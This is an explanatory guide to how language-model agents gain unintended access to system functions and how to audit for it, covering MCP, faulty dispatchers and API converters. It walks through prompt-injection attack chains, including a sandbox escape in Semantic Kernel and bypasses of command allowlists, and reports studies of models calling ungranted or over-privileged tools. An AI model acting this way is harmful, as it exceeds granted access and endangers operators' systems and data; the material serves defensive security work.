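# How language models get access to system functions by mistake, and how to audit for it

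## How a language model comes to call system functions

A large language model takes in text and produces text, so on its own it cannot open a file, look up a customer or send a payment. Developers give it these abilities by connecting it to tools, which are functions that an application lets the model call by name, with arguments the model writes. An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. Some tools only convert a currency or fetch the weather. Others, called system functions, act on the machine or on internal services, for example by writing files, running commands, querying a database or calling an administrative API (an interface through which one program controls another).

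Developers often build agents to give a model access to system functions, but sometimes the model gets more access than anyone intended. The causes are mostly ordinary software errors, such as a function registered as a tool by mistake (as happened in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's framework for building agents), a database login with too many rights, or a server open to the whole internet. These errors are easy to miss because an agent with too much access does its normal work just as well as one with the right amount.

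### One tool call, step by step

A shop's support assistant, for example, might answer customers' messages about their parcels and need two functions: `look_up_order`, which returns the status of an order, and `create_return`, which opens a return. The shop's developer writes both as ordinary code, registers them with the application, and supplies a definition for each. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* says a definition includes a name, a description of when and how to use the function, and a schema, which specifies the function's arguments in machine-readable form. The schema for `look_up_order` might require one argument, the order number, as text.

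The application sends these definitions to the model along with the customer's message. OpenAI inserts them into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes the conversation, so the model receives them as more text. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives only the schema and, later, the result, not the function's code. A description therefore doesn't limit what a function can do. For example, `create_return` might also be able to change a delivery address, even if its description doesn't mention it.

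When a customer asks where order 4417 is, the model writes a call. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the call consists of an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the arguments. Nothing happens in the shop's systems until the dispatcher, the application code that receives the call and runs the matching function, runs `look_up_order` with those arguments. The dispatcher then sends the output back to the model under the same identifier. The model either answers the customer or writes another call, perhaps to `create_return`, and the loop continues until the model stops requesting tools. If a call lacks an argument, the application can return the error message as the result, and Anthropic's models will usually try a corrected version two or three times before giving up.

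The model never runs anything itself and acts only through code that a developer wrote or chose. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and the developer only switches the tool on. The sample dispatcher in OpenAI's guide has one branch for each known function and raises an error for any other name. A dispatcher without this check can behave quite differently, as a case below shows.

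### The Model Context Protocol

Writing every function by hand becomes tedious when the orders, payments and parcel tracking are in different systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets a server offer tools and data to applications that run language models. It is now very common. When the current version was released on 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for MCP's main developer kits.

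Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes a host, a client and a server. The host is the application that runs the model, here the support assistant. The server is a program that offers tools, here perhaps one supplied by the maker of the order system. The client is a connector inside the host, and each client talks to exactly one server. A local server runs on the same machine as the host and exchanges messages with it directly, while a remote server answers web requests over a network. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a local server shares the host's zone of trust. A remote server has to check who is calling, but 40.55% of the 7,973 live remote servers found in the study did not.

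The client mainly uses two requests. With `tools/list`, it gets the names, descriptions and schemas of the server's tools. With `tools/call`, it sends one tool's name and a set of arguments, and gets the result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host collects the tools from all connected servers into a single registry that the model can use. A developer who connects the order system's server for two functions therefore gets all its other tools too, unless the host filters the list.

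Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tools, allows a server to change its list of tools over time and to return different tools to callers with different permissions. The server must implement access controls, and it answers a call to a tool it does not have with an "Unknown tool" error. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse a call. Since the July 2026 version, every request stands alone, with no opening handshake. A server therefore cannot rely on the list it sent earlier to block calls, and has to check on each call whether the caller may use the tool.

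### Advertised tools, executable tools and effective reach

The shop intends its assistant to have two functions and to use them only on the orders of the customer in the chat. To check whether the assistant's actual access matches that intention, an auditor has to look in three places, because access can be too wide in any one of them while the other two look fine.

The advertised tools are those whose names and descriptions the application sends to the model. If the order system's server also offers `refund_payment` and the host passes it along, the advertised set is too large. This kind of excess is the easiest to see because the request lists the tools. But a request from the start of a conversation may not list them all. For example, OpenAI's tool search lets an application leave out definitions and load them when the model searches for them.

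The executable tools are the functions the dispatcher would run if the model named them, whether or not they were advertised. This set can be larger than the advertised one. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (Czapla, 2026) describes one such case. Piotr Czapla was working in a coding environment when a Claude model called a function that nobody had granted it, with arguments it had made up, and the call succeeded. Czapla then reproduced the problem with an MCP connection to the code-hosting site GitHub. The application offered the model only one tool, `list_issues`, but the model called another, `get_me`, and obtained the account's email address.

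This happened because the library took a list of definitions to send to the model and, separately, a collection of functions in which to look up the name the model returned. If a developer shortened the list but not the collection, the model could still call the functions removed from the list, because the dispatcher searched the collection. If a developer supplied only the list, the library built the collection from it, so the two matched. The fix is a single check, before running a call, that its name is among the granted tools. Czapla's own libraries now do this.

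A test may well miss this fault, because models nearly always decline to call a tool they were not offered. In one of Czapla's trials, adding a single exclamation mark turned a forbidden call into a refusal. Refusals in a developer's first few attempts reflect the model's habits, so they don't show whether the dispatcher would block such a call.

Effective reach is every operation on every resource that the tools' credentials, network position and machine allow. Suppose `look_up_order` logs in to the shop's database with an account that can also read staff salaries and delete rows. The advertised and executable sets are exactly right, but the reach is far too wide. The function determines how much of that reach the model can use. If `look_up_order` runs one fixed query and treats the order number strictly as a value, the extra permissions go unused unless someone finds a flaw in the code.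 If it accepts any database query the model writes, the model can use all of them immediately. Reach is therefore an upper bound on what the model can do, and it matters most when another safeguard fails.

### What makes an exposure accidental

Accidental exposure is access a model has, in any of these three places, that its task does not need and that nobody decided to grant. Suppose the shop's manager decides that the assistant may issue refunds of any size with no human check, and enters this in the approved tool list, the written record of the tools, parameters and permissions an agent is meant to have. This may be a terrible idea, but it is not accidental exposure, because the manager chose it. Comparing the system with the list will show no difference, and the remedy is to ask the manager why and argue for a change. An accidental `refund_payment` needs a different remedy, because people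 can't argue about a function they don't know is there.

It is not always clear whether access was given by mistake. A developer may install a package of forty functions to use two of them, while vaguely aware of the others. It seems most useful to count the other thirty-eight as accidental unless someone looked at them and chose to keep them, because vague awareness leaves no record for an auditor to check.

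### Why the excess matters even when the model works as designed

An unneeded function is a risk mainly because the model might call it when the task doesn't require it. There are two reasons to think this could happen.

The better known is prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input causes it to follow an attacker's instructions. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted by ReversingLabs, traces the weakness to the design of these systems. Instructions and data both arrive through the model's context window, and there is no dependable way to keep them apart. Anyone who can write into the model's input can therefore try to steer its function calls. For the support assistant, that means every customer and anyone whose words end up in an order record, such as the sender of a gift note. A successful attacker gains very little if the assistant has only its two functions,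 confined to the customer's own orders. If it also had functions to export the customer list and send email, the same gift note could cause a data breach.

Developers often defend against this by giving an agent that reads untrusted text no access to secrets, or no means of sending them out. Czapla observes that a loose dispatcher undoes this defence without the developer noticing, because the missing capability may be in the environment under a name the model can guess. OWASP, the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project, assumes in its 2026 risk list that models will be deceived. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the list's advice to developers: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP advises them to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

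The other reason is that models sometimes choose a more powerful tool than the task needs, even without an attacker. For *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models tested, confirmed that any of the six tools could complete the task, and human reviewers then confirmed it too. A model therefore overreached if it picked a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

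The problem got worse when the narrow tools failed. The experimenters had these tools return temporary faults, such as connection errors, that were unrelated to whether the task needed a more powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. These were simulations, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the exact rates will be out of date. The same pattern could still plausibly occur in a real shop when its order database is slow.

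*FORTIS* (2026), another benchmark run without attackers, identified some of the models' mistaken reasoning. Models treated a request about several items as a reason to use a tool that covers all items, when they could have used the narrower tool repeatedly. For example, if a customer asks about five orders, a model might export all orders.

Privilege labels help somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that telling models how much privilege each tool carries reduced premature use of powerful tools in every model where such use could be measured, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. But developers can label only the tools they know about, so labels don't help with tools exposed by accident.

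The older and more reliable solution is least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. For an MCP server, the Agentic AI Foundation interprets this as a credential limited to what the tools need, separate read and write access, and limits enforced somewhere the operator controls. It cites an arrangement at GitHub where the MCP server can only read, a separate job with its own permissions does the writing, and a gateway restricts which tools an agent can see.

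### Excessive agency in OWASP's lists

Security practitioners mostly discuss these problems under the name "excessive agency". OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses the term for any weakness that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output lead to damaging actions, whatever made the model go wrong. OWASP gives three root causes. Excessive functionality means the agent has functions it does not need, for example because a developer chose a document-reading tool that can also delete documents, or because a plugin from an early trial is still connected. Excessive permissions means the tools have more access to other systems than they need, such as a database account that can write when the tool only needs to read. Excessive autonomy means high-impact actions go ahead without anyone confirming them.

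OWASP's example combines excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. An assistant summarises a user's email through a plugin that can also send messages, and a malicious incoming email makes it search the inbox and forward what it finds. A plugin that can only read email, a read-only login, or a requirement that the user press "send" would each have stopped the theft.

Accidental exposure falls mainly under the first two causes. Unneeded tools, whether advertised or executable, are excessive functionality, and unneeded reach is mostly excessive permissions. Autonomy is more often a deliberate choice, though it determines how far a mistaken call gets before a person notices. OWASP's category is also wider than accidental exposure because it includes access that someone granted on purpose.

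Excessive agency rose from sixth in the 2025 list to third in the 2026 list, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. OWASP (2026) released the new list in early August. Earlier editions relied on expert judgment alone. For the 2026 list, ReversingLabs reports, the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and used automated classifiers to sort the 6,639 that had enough detail. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of each final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

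With weights like these, a category could rise in the ranking on concern alone, and prompt injection comes close to doing so. It would have missed the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to defend against it, so few clear cases become public. By contrast, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity called excessive agency the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly, in OWASP's September announcement (2026).

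Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the new ranking. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", because a system can repair its own security gaps only if it is free to act on them. His argument concerns access that operators grant on purpose, since they can hardly weigh the benefits of access they don't know about. The ranking counts deliberate and accidental grants together, so it gives no estimate of how often access is granted by mistake.

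## Functions registered as tools by mistake

Incident counts rarely separate mistakes from bad decisions, but the difference is sometimes clear in individual cases. In one of the clearest, a single misplaced line in Semantic Kernel let models write files to any path on the machine running the agent. Developers can make similar mistakes by registering a whole class of functions, loading a toolkit, leaving a test tool in place, offering a function that is far too general, or writing a dispatcher that runs any function whose name it receives.

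### A stray attribute in Semantic Kernel

Semantic Kernel groups functions into plugins. The `SessionsPythonPlugin` plugin lets a model run Python code it has written. Because this code is unpredictable, the plugin runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files, in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The code can't access the host, the machine where the agent runs. Applications sometimes need to move files between the host and the sandbox, so the plugin also has helper functions for uploading and downloading, which run on the host.

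In the .NET version of the framework, a developer turns a function into a tool by writing the attribute `[KernelFunction]` above it. Microsoft found that someone had accidentally put this attribute on `DownloadFileAsync`, the helper that copies a file from the sandbox to the host. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

```csharp
[KernelFunction]      // the mistake
public async Task DownloadFileAsync(string fileName, string localFilePath)
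{
    // fetch the file from the sandbox, then save it on the host
    File.WriteAllBytes(localFilePath, data);
}
```

One attribute was enough to expose the download helper because, according to Microsoft's *Function Choice Behaviors*, the framework advertises every function of every registered plugin unless the developer passes a narrower list. An application that used the plugin with default settings therefore gave its model access to the helper, along with a description of the helper's arguments. One argument, `localFilePath`, determined where on the host the function saved the file. Whoever wrote the helper presumably expected a developer to supply that path, and the code accepted any path.

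This let an attacker escape the sandbox in two tool calls. The attacker would first use prompt injection to get the model to create a program with the code-running tool inside the sandbox, where it could not harm the host. The attacker would then get the model to call the download helper and save the program in the host's Windows Startup folder, so that it would run the next time a user signed in. The attacker did not need to break the sandbox's isolation, because the plugin itself copied the file to the host.

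Microsoft also found that the upload helper in both the .NET and Python versions accepted any path on the host. A prompt injection could therefore copy a private file, such as a login key, from the host into the sandbox.

The public CVE catalogue of software flaws lists the download problem as CVE-2026-25592. Its entry, MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), dates from 6 February 2026 and gives a severity score of 10 out of 10. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) gives the same flaw a 9.9, although both entries rate every component of the score identically. On 9 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

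The flaw affects .NET versions before 1.71.0. Lutra Security's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) preserves an early copy of the catalogue entry, which named 1.70.0 as the fixed version. A team that upgraded to 1.70.0 on the first day and hasn't checked the entry since could still be running an affected version. The GitHub advisory reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026) also lists Python versions before 1.39.3, probably because of the upload flaw, although its text mentions only .NET.

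Microsoft's main fix was to delete the attribute, which stops the attack by itself because the model can no longer call the helper. For developers who call the helper from their own code, Microsoft added a check that works out the full path and compares it with a list of permitted directories. Miggo's *CVE-2026-25592* adds that the patch turned file transfers off by default. To turn them on, a developer has to set `EnableDangerousFileUploads` and list the allowed directories.

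Teams that couldn't upgrade immediately could add a function invocation filter, which is application code that inspects tool calls. The filter would reject any upload or download whose path wasn't on an approved list. The model could still see the download helper and call it, but only with approved paths. Microsoft also published log searches that teams could use to check whether anyone had attacked their agents before they upgraded.

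The stray attribute added a function to both the advertised set and the executable set. A reviewer can find this kind of error by searching for every `[KernelFunction]` and checking whether someone meant the model to call the function beneath it. The search has to include the framework's own plugins, because the developers of the affected applications had made no mistake in their own code.

Similar cases are hard to find in vulnerability databases. NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026), the US government's entry, classifies the flaw as path traversal, which means that a program fails to confine a file path to the right directory. This is accurate, but it omits that the model could call the helper. The missing path check would have mattered much less if only developers had been able to call it. Anyone counting accidentally exposed tools by weakness class would therefore miss this case.

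### A flaw that a list of tools does not reveal

Microsoft disclosed a second flaw in Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-26030, alongside the download problem. Like the first, it let an attacker run code on the host through prompt injection and scored 10. But here the developers had meant to expose the tool, and the fault was in how it handled its argument.

Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the problem with an agent that finds hotels. The model passed a city name to the agent's search function. The framework inserted the name into a line of Python code that compared it with the city in each hotel's record, then evaluated the line. A specially written "city" could end the string early, so that Python treated the rest of the text as code.

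Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this risk. Before evaluating the line, the framework checked it against a list of dangerous names and removed Python's built-in functions. The researchers got past both safeguards by using names missing from the list and reaching the system's functions without the built-in functions. A single prompt could then start the calculator program on the machine running the agent. The fix adds lists of permitted operations and functions, so code the developers hadn't thought of fails the check.

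MITRE's *Microsoft Semantic Kernel InMemoryVectorStore filter functionality vulnerable to remote code execution* (19 February 2026) lists Python releases before 1.39.4 as affected. It advises teams that can't upgrade to keep the in-memory store behind the search out of production.

An auditor who compared each agent's tools with its approved tool list would catch the download helper, because nobody would have approved it, but would miss the fault in the hotel agent. That agent's advertised and executable sets contained only the search function it was supposed to have, but its effective reach included any command its account could run. To find the fault, someone has to read the function and trace the argument the model supplies to the place where the program uses it.

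### Registering a whole class or file

Labelling functions one at a time is tedious, so some libraries register many at once. ToolRegistry, a Python library, has a function called `register_from_class` that turns the public methods of a class into tools. (A class is a bundle of related functions, which programmers call methods.) The developer of the shop's support assistant might write:

```python
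class Orders:
    def look_up_order(self, number): ...
    def create_return(self, number): ...
    def purge_old_orders(self, before): ...   # for the nightly clean-up

registry.register_from_class(Orders, instance=Orders())
```

The assistant needs two of these methods and gets all three. It may also get methods that the class inherits from a parent class, which ToolRegistry registers by default, according to its *Class-based Tools Usage Guide*. In the guide's example, a calculator class with one method of its own produces three tools because it inherits two methods from its parent. In a real project, the parent may well be in a different file. Setting `traverse_mro=False` leaves the inherited methods out.

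The set of tools can also grow after the first review. If a colleague adds a `cancel_all_orders` method for the warehouse team next year, the assistant can call it as soon as the application restarts. The change contains nothing about agents or models, so whoever reviews it has no particular reason to think of them.

Registering a whole file carries the same risk. EvoFabric, a framework for building agents, has a loader that collects the functions in a Python file, except those inside classes. Developers can supply name patterns to include or exclude functions, but the loader applies no filter by default, so any helper functions in the file become available along with the intended tools.

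The same problem can arise without a language model. GCVE lists a flaw from March 2024, CVE-2024-28121, in `stimulus_reflex`, a library for the Ruby on Rails web framework. A browser could run a method on the server by sending its name, and the server accepted more methods than its developers expected, some of which had security implications.

Registering a whole class or file enlarges both the set of functions advertised to the model and the set it can execute. In the code, this appears as a registration call that names a class or a file but no functions. The safest fix is to register a list of function names instead. This takes a few more lines, but a new function isn't exposed to the model until someone adds it to the list.

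### Loading a toolkit for one function

Loading someone else's toolkit causes a similar excess, and the developer is less likely to know what is in it. ToolRegistry comes with a ready-made class of file functions called `FileOps`. An agent that only has to read files might load it like this:

```python
registry.register_from_class(FileOps)   # the task needs only read_file
```

The guide's sample output shows `write_file` alongside `read_file`. OWASP gives an example of the same problem, in which an extension for reading documents can also delete them. Programs that convert an entire web API into tools can expose many more unneeded functions.

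Most toolkits have some way to select functions. In the Python version of Semantic Kernel, for example, a developer can advertise one function and leave out the rest of its plugin:

```python
FunctionChoiceBehavior.Auto(
    filters={"included_functions": ["get_weather_for_city"]}
)
```

An empty function list gives the model no functions in the .NET version, but Microsoft's documentation warns that an empty `included_functions` list has no effect in the Python version, so the model gets them all. If a Python application builds the list from each user's permissions, the model would get access to every registered function when a user has no permissions.

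Loading a toolkit adds its functions to both the advertised and the executable sets. A selection filter shrinks the advertised set, but it may not shrink the executable set, depending on the dispatcher. A reviewer would see only an import and a single registration call, which don't show how many functions the toolkit contains. It is worth opening the toolkit or printing the resulting tools before deciding that the registration is harmless.

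### Test and debug tools left in production

Developers give agents extra tools while building them, for example to inspect a database or try out a plugin. These can stay connected by oversight, like the trial plugin in OWASP's example, or because of a setting:

```python
tools = [look_up_order, create_return]
if settings.DEBUG:            # still true on the production server
    tools.append(run_sql)
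```

The code does what its author intended, and the mistake is in the production settings, so a reviewer who reads only the code would see a sensible precaution. The warning signs are tools that appear only under some condition, tools imported from test folders, and names containing words such as "debug" or "tmp". For each one, the reviewer has to check the setting that the live system uses. If the condition holds there, the model is told about the tool and can run it.

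Sometimes the leftover is an entire agent. ServiceNow, whose software many large companies use to handle internal requests, supplied customers with example agents, one of which had a tool that could create a record in any table, including those that define users and their roles. The security company AppOmni reported in October 2025 that an attacker could use this agent to create an administrator account without logging in.

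The attack relied on a separate flaw, CVE-2025-12420, which let a stranger impersonate any user whose email address they knew. It also relied on an internal workflow that AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, had found. The workflow would run any active agent, deployed or not, if the user had the necessary permissions. People had generally believed that, outside testing, an agent ran only if someone had deployed it to a suitable chat channel.

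The record-creating tool asked for confirmation before acting, but the attacker was in the conversation as the impersonated user and could tell the agent to proceed. ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week of the report by changing the shared credentials behind the impersonation and removing the example agent. AppOmni, which sells security products for ServiceNow, advises customers to review agents that have been idle for more than 90 days and switch off those they don't need.

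ServiceNow had included the agent on purpose, but its customers had not asked for it. For customers, this fits the definition of accidental exposure, because their work didn't need the agent and they had not decided to give it such access. They had no code of their own to review, so only an inventory of active agents would have revealed it.

Debug interfaces create a different problem because they open another route to existing tools. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM's researchers carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. One product let users design agents and write custom tools for them. Its debug interface ran any custom tool with any arguments, without involving a model. These calls therefore bypassed the safety filters around the model, and a user could run arbitrary code on the platform's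 servers.

Although the interface didn't enlarge the model's set of tools, it shows why a reviewer should look for all code that can run a tool, not only the loop that handles the model's calls. The platform's developers had imposed few restrictions because they regarded it as a playground, and they expected users to add safeguards before production. But users could publish an agent directly from the playground to a public web address.

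### A general function for a narrow job

When a task needs one database query, it can be quicker to give the model a function that runs any query:

```python
def run_sql(query: str):              # any statement the model writes
    return db.execute(query)

def order_status(number: int):        # one fixed statement
    return db.execute(
        "SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ?", (number,))
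```

Either function adds one entry to the advertised and executable sets, so counting tools won't tell them apart. They differ in how many of the database login's rights the model can use. A function that runs shell commands usually gives even broader access, because it lets the model do most of what the application's account can do on the machine. If the agent previously had no tool that could start programs, its effective reach grows too.

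Developers often try to narrow a general function by checking each command before running it. Eykholt and colleagues tested such a check in the other IBM product, an assistant that diagnoses bugs reported on GitHub. It had functions for browsing files and a terminal tool for running commands. The developers had restricted the terminal tool to a list of permitted commands, banned certain options, and blocked the redirection of output. They had chosen the permitted commands largely from those used often in benchmark runs, although frequency of use is a poor guide to what a command can do.

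The check failed in two ways. It permitted `find` and `sed`, which normally search for files and edit text but also have little-known features that start other programs. The developers had banned one such feature of `find` but overlooked another. The check also skipped the list of banned commands whenever it recognised a permitted one, so an attacker could add a banned command to the end of a permitted one. An attacker who could report a bug could hide instructions in the report and, once the project's owner asked the assistant to look at it, run commands on the system that hosted the assistant.

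GitHub's formatting can hide text from human readers while leaving it in the raw version that the model receives. An owner who tags a report for the assistant could therefore be consenting to instructions they had no practical way of seeing. This makes the developers' argument that tagging a report means consenting to everything the assistant then does unconvincing.

A tool may also do much more than its name suggests. OSV's *GHSA-jfpc-wj3m-qw2m* (2026) describes a flaw with a severity score of 9.6 in CAI, a framework for cybersecurity agents. CAI's `find_file` tool inserted arguments directly into a shell command, so a file search could also run other commands. As with the hotel search, a list of approved tools would not reveal the problem.

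A reviewer should look for text parameters with names like `command`, `query`, `code` or `args`, and for places where the program passes text from the model to a shell, a database or Python's `eval`. OWASP recommends replacing an open-ended tool with one built for the specific task. For example, an agent that only has to write output to a file should have a file-writing function and no shell. This is usually better than a stricter command check, because the developer no longer has to anticipate everything a command might do. Some agents, such as those that write and test software, need a shell, so their limits have to come mainly from the machine and account on which it runs.

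### Dispatchers that run unadvertised functions

For the errors described so far, inspecting the tools offered to the model would at least reveal the function, even if its name looked harmless. But a faulty dispatcher can run functions that the application never offered, as in Czapla's GitHub test. Other developers reported the same kind of fault in several projects in 2026.

One was Spring AI, a framework for adding language models to Java applications. Each request carries its own list of tools, and the application describes only those to the model. HeroDevs' *CVE-2026-59318* shows what happened when the model named a tool that wasn't on the list. In simplified form, translated into Python:

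```python
tool = request_tools.get(name)
if tool is None:
    tool = all_tools.get(name)     # every tool in the application
return tool(**arguments)
```

Suppose the shop runs its customer chat and its staff console in one application. The developer leaves `refund_payment` out of the tools listed in customer requests, but the dispatcher can still find it among the staff tools. A customer who guesses the name and persuades the model to call it could issue a refund, unless the function itself checks that the user is authorized.

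HeroDevs, which sells support for older software, traces the fault to a 2025 preview release. Spring's *DefaultToolCallingManager Global Resolver Fallback Allows Unadvertised Tool Dispatch via Prompt Injection* (2026), published on 20 August, lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.9, 1.1.0 to 1.1.8 and 2.0.0 as affected. The free fix is version 2.0.1, but only customers with enterprise support can get fixes for the two older lines.

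Spring rated the flaw medium. The US standards agency NIST gave it 9.8 out of 10, according to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-59318*. No general score can capture the risk to a particular application, because it depends on what else the application has registered. The risk is low if the only other tool fetches the weather, but it could be serious if there are administrative tools.

PraisonAI, a Python framework for agents, had an even looser dispatcher. As Corgea's *PraisonAI has unsafe tool resolution in `ToolExecutionMixin.execute_tool`* explains, the dispatcher looked for the requested name among the agent's declared tools and then in a shared registry. If both searches failed, it tried the functions in its own module, then those in the application's main program. A function could therefore run even if nobody had registered it as a tool. The person who reported the flaw confirmed this by giving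 an agent an empty tool list, defining a function in the main program and passing its name to the dispatcher, which ran the function.

PraisonAI had a permission setting that could have blocked the call. Its default value was `None`, which the code treated as permission for all tools, though a reader might take it to mean that no tools were allowed. The project's tests checked that an undeclared tool name would pass the approval step, so a developer who tightened the default would have seen those tests fail and might have concluded that the change was wrong.

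An MCP server can have the same fault on its side of the connection. Corgea's *MCP Server Kubernetes* describes a server for managing Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Operators could restrict the server's tools with any of three settings, for example to read-only tools. The server applied these restrictions when a client asked for the list of tools, but not when a client called one. Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security tried all three settings and found that the delete tool was missing from the list each time but still deleted part of the running system when called. Version 3.6.0 also applies the restrictions to calls.

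The host application partly determines whether a model could exploit the Kubernetes flaw. If the host checks every call against the tool list it received from the server, it will not forward a call to a hidden tool. The host in Czapla's GitHub test made no such check. Even when a host does check, other programs that can reach the server can still call its tools directly.

In all these cases the advertised set can be exactly right while the executable set is too large. Reading the requests sent to the model won't reveal the problem, and neither will asking the model which tools it has. A reviewer needs to find the line where the dispatcher turns a name into a function, then check which collection it searches and what it does when the search fails. Warning signs include a fallback to a second collection, and Python's `globals()` or `getattr`, which can retrieve functions by name whether or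 not anyone registered them. The dispatcher should search only the tools granted to the current request and return an error for any other name:

```python
if name not in request_tools:
    raise UnknownTool(name)
return request_tools[name](**arguments)
```

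## Whole APIs turned into tools automatically

A company that already runs a web service can use a converter program instead of writing tools by hand. The converter reads a description of the service and makes one tool from each endpoint, which is a single operation at a web address, such as fetching an order or deleting a customer. Unless the developer narrows the conversion, the model gets every endpoint, including those meant for staff and administrators. The mistake resembles registering a whole class, but a web service is often much larger, and several teams may add to it.

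### How a converter works

Most converters start from an OpenAPI description, a machine-readable list of a service's endpoints. For each endpoint, the description gives the address, the parameters and the method, which is usually GET for reading, POST for creating, PUT for replacing or DELETE for deleting. It also normally gives a unique name, the operation ID. Some endpoints also have tags, labels that developers mostly use to group endpoints on documentation pages. FastAPI, a Python framework for web services, generates this description from the code.

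FastAPI-MCP, from the company Tadata, turns a FastAPI service into an MCP server. It needs very little code:

```python
server = FastApiMCP(app)    # app is the shop's existing web service
server.mount_http()         # tools now available at /mcp
```

In the source code of Tadata's *FastAPI-MCP*, the converter generates the OpenAPI description and makes a tool from each endpoint, using the operation ID as the tool's name. It also builds a table that links each name to an address and a method. When the model calls a tool, the dispatcher looks up the name in this table, sends the web service a request with the arguments, and returns the response as text.

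The converter keeps every tool unless the developer sets a filter, so nobody has to decide whether the model should have a particular endpoint. In its own guide, Tadata advises developers not to expose every endpoint and to leave out PUT and DELETE unless absolutely necessary. The software doesn't enforce this advice, so a developer who only copies the quick-start example exposes everything.

The converter reads the endpoints once, when the program creates the server, so endpoints defined later don't become tools. Tadata suggests creating the server after defining all the endpoints, or calling `setup_server()` to read them again. Either change adds the endpoint the developer wanted and any others the converter had missed, unless a filter removes them.

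### Twelve endpoints, two of them wanted

Suppose the shop's web service has 12 endpoints. The support assistant needs two of them, `look_up_order` and `create_return`. Seven others, such as `refund_payment`, are for staff, and three are administrative. Two of the administrative endpoints are tagged "admin", but the developer of the third, `purge_customers`, forgot to add the tag. Until now this did no harm, because the tag only affected a documentation page.

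Tadata's *Customization* describes four filters, which include or exclude endpoints by operation ID or by tag. The shop would get these results:

| Filter | Tools the model gets | Unintended tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 |
| Exclude the tag "admin" | 10 | 8 |
| Exclude the tag "admin" and the operation `purge_customers` | 12 | 10 |
| Include the two wanted operations and exclude the tag "admin" | 10 | 8 |
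| Include the two wanted operations | 2 | 0 |

Excluding the tag still leaves `purge_customers`, which has no tag, and the seven staff endpoints, which nobody thought to exclude, available as tools. Tagging `purge_customers` correctly would remove it but not the other seven.

Combining the two filters gives worse results than most developers would expect, because FastAPI-MCP keeps any endpoint that passes at least one of them. Excluding `purge_customers` by name keeps the other 11 endpoints, including the two tagged "admin". Excluding the tag keeps 10, including `purge_customers`, so the two filters together keep all 12. A developer who excluded the tag, noticed that `purge_customers` lacked it, and then excluded that endpoint by name would therefore bring back the two "admin" endpoints.

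Tadata documents this rule, stating in a short note that endpoints matching either criterion will be included. But its only example of combined criteria uses two inclusions, where a reader would expect the results to be added together.

### Why inclusion lists fail more safely

To write a correct exclusion list, a developer has to know about every endpoint the model should not have, including those nobody has written yet. If a colleague adds `change_prices` for the staff next month, the shop's "admin" exclusion won't exclude it, and the assistant will have 11 tools after the next restart, whereas with the inclusion list it would still have two.

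Labelling errors are also easier to miss with an exclusion list than with an inclusion list. If a tag is missing or misspelt in an exclusion list, the model gets an extra tool, and nobody notices because the assistant works as before. A misspelt name in an inclusion list usually removes a tool, so someone investigates when the assistant can't do part of its job.

Even a correctly spelt tag can fail to match. A converter from the software company Progress rewrites tags into a standard form, so "APSV Transport" becomes "group:apsv-transport". Progress' *Configure routes* recommends using the rewritten form in filters. An exclusion rule that uses the original tag might match nothing and leave the tagged endpoints exposed.

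An inclusion list gives the most protection when it names individual endpoints. If the shop included everything with the tag "orders", a new staff endpoint for cancelling orders would probably have that tag and be included too. Address patterns have the same weakness. One of Progress's examples is meant to allow two POST endpoints, but its rule admits every POST request to an address under `/orders/`. If someone later adds a refund endpoint there, the rule will admit it too.

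FastAPI-MCP has an exception to the rule that a misspelt inclusion is harmless. Tadata's code trims the dispatcher's table only if the filter leaves at least one tool. If someone misspells both of the shop's operation names, the server advertises no tools, but the table still contains all 12 endpoints, so a caller who already knew an endpoint's name could apparently still run it.

An inclusion list also doesn't limit what an approved endpoint does. If a colleague adds a `refund_amount` parameter to `create_return`, the converter adds it to the tool's schema even if the list stays the same.

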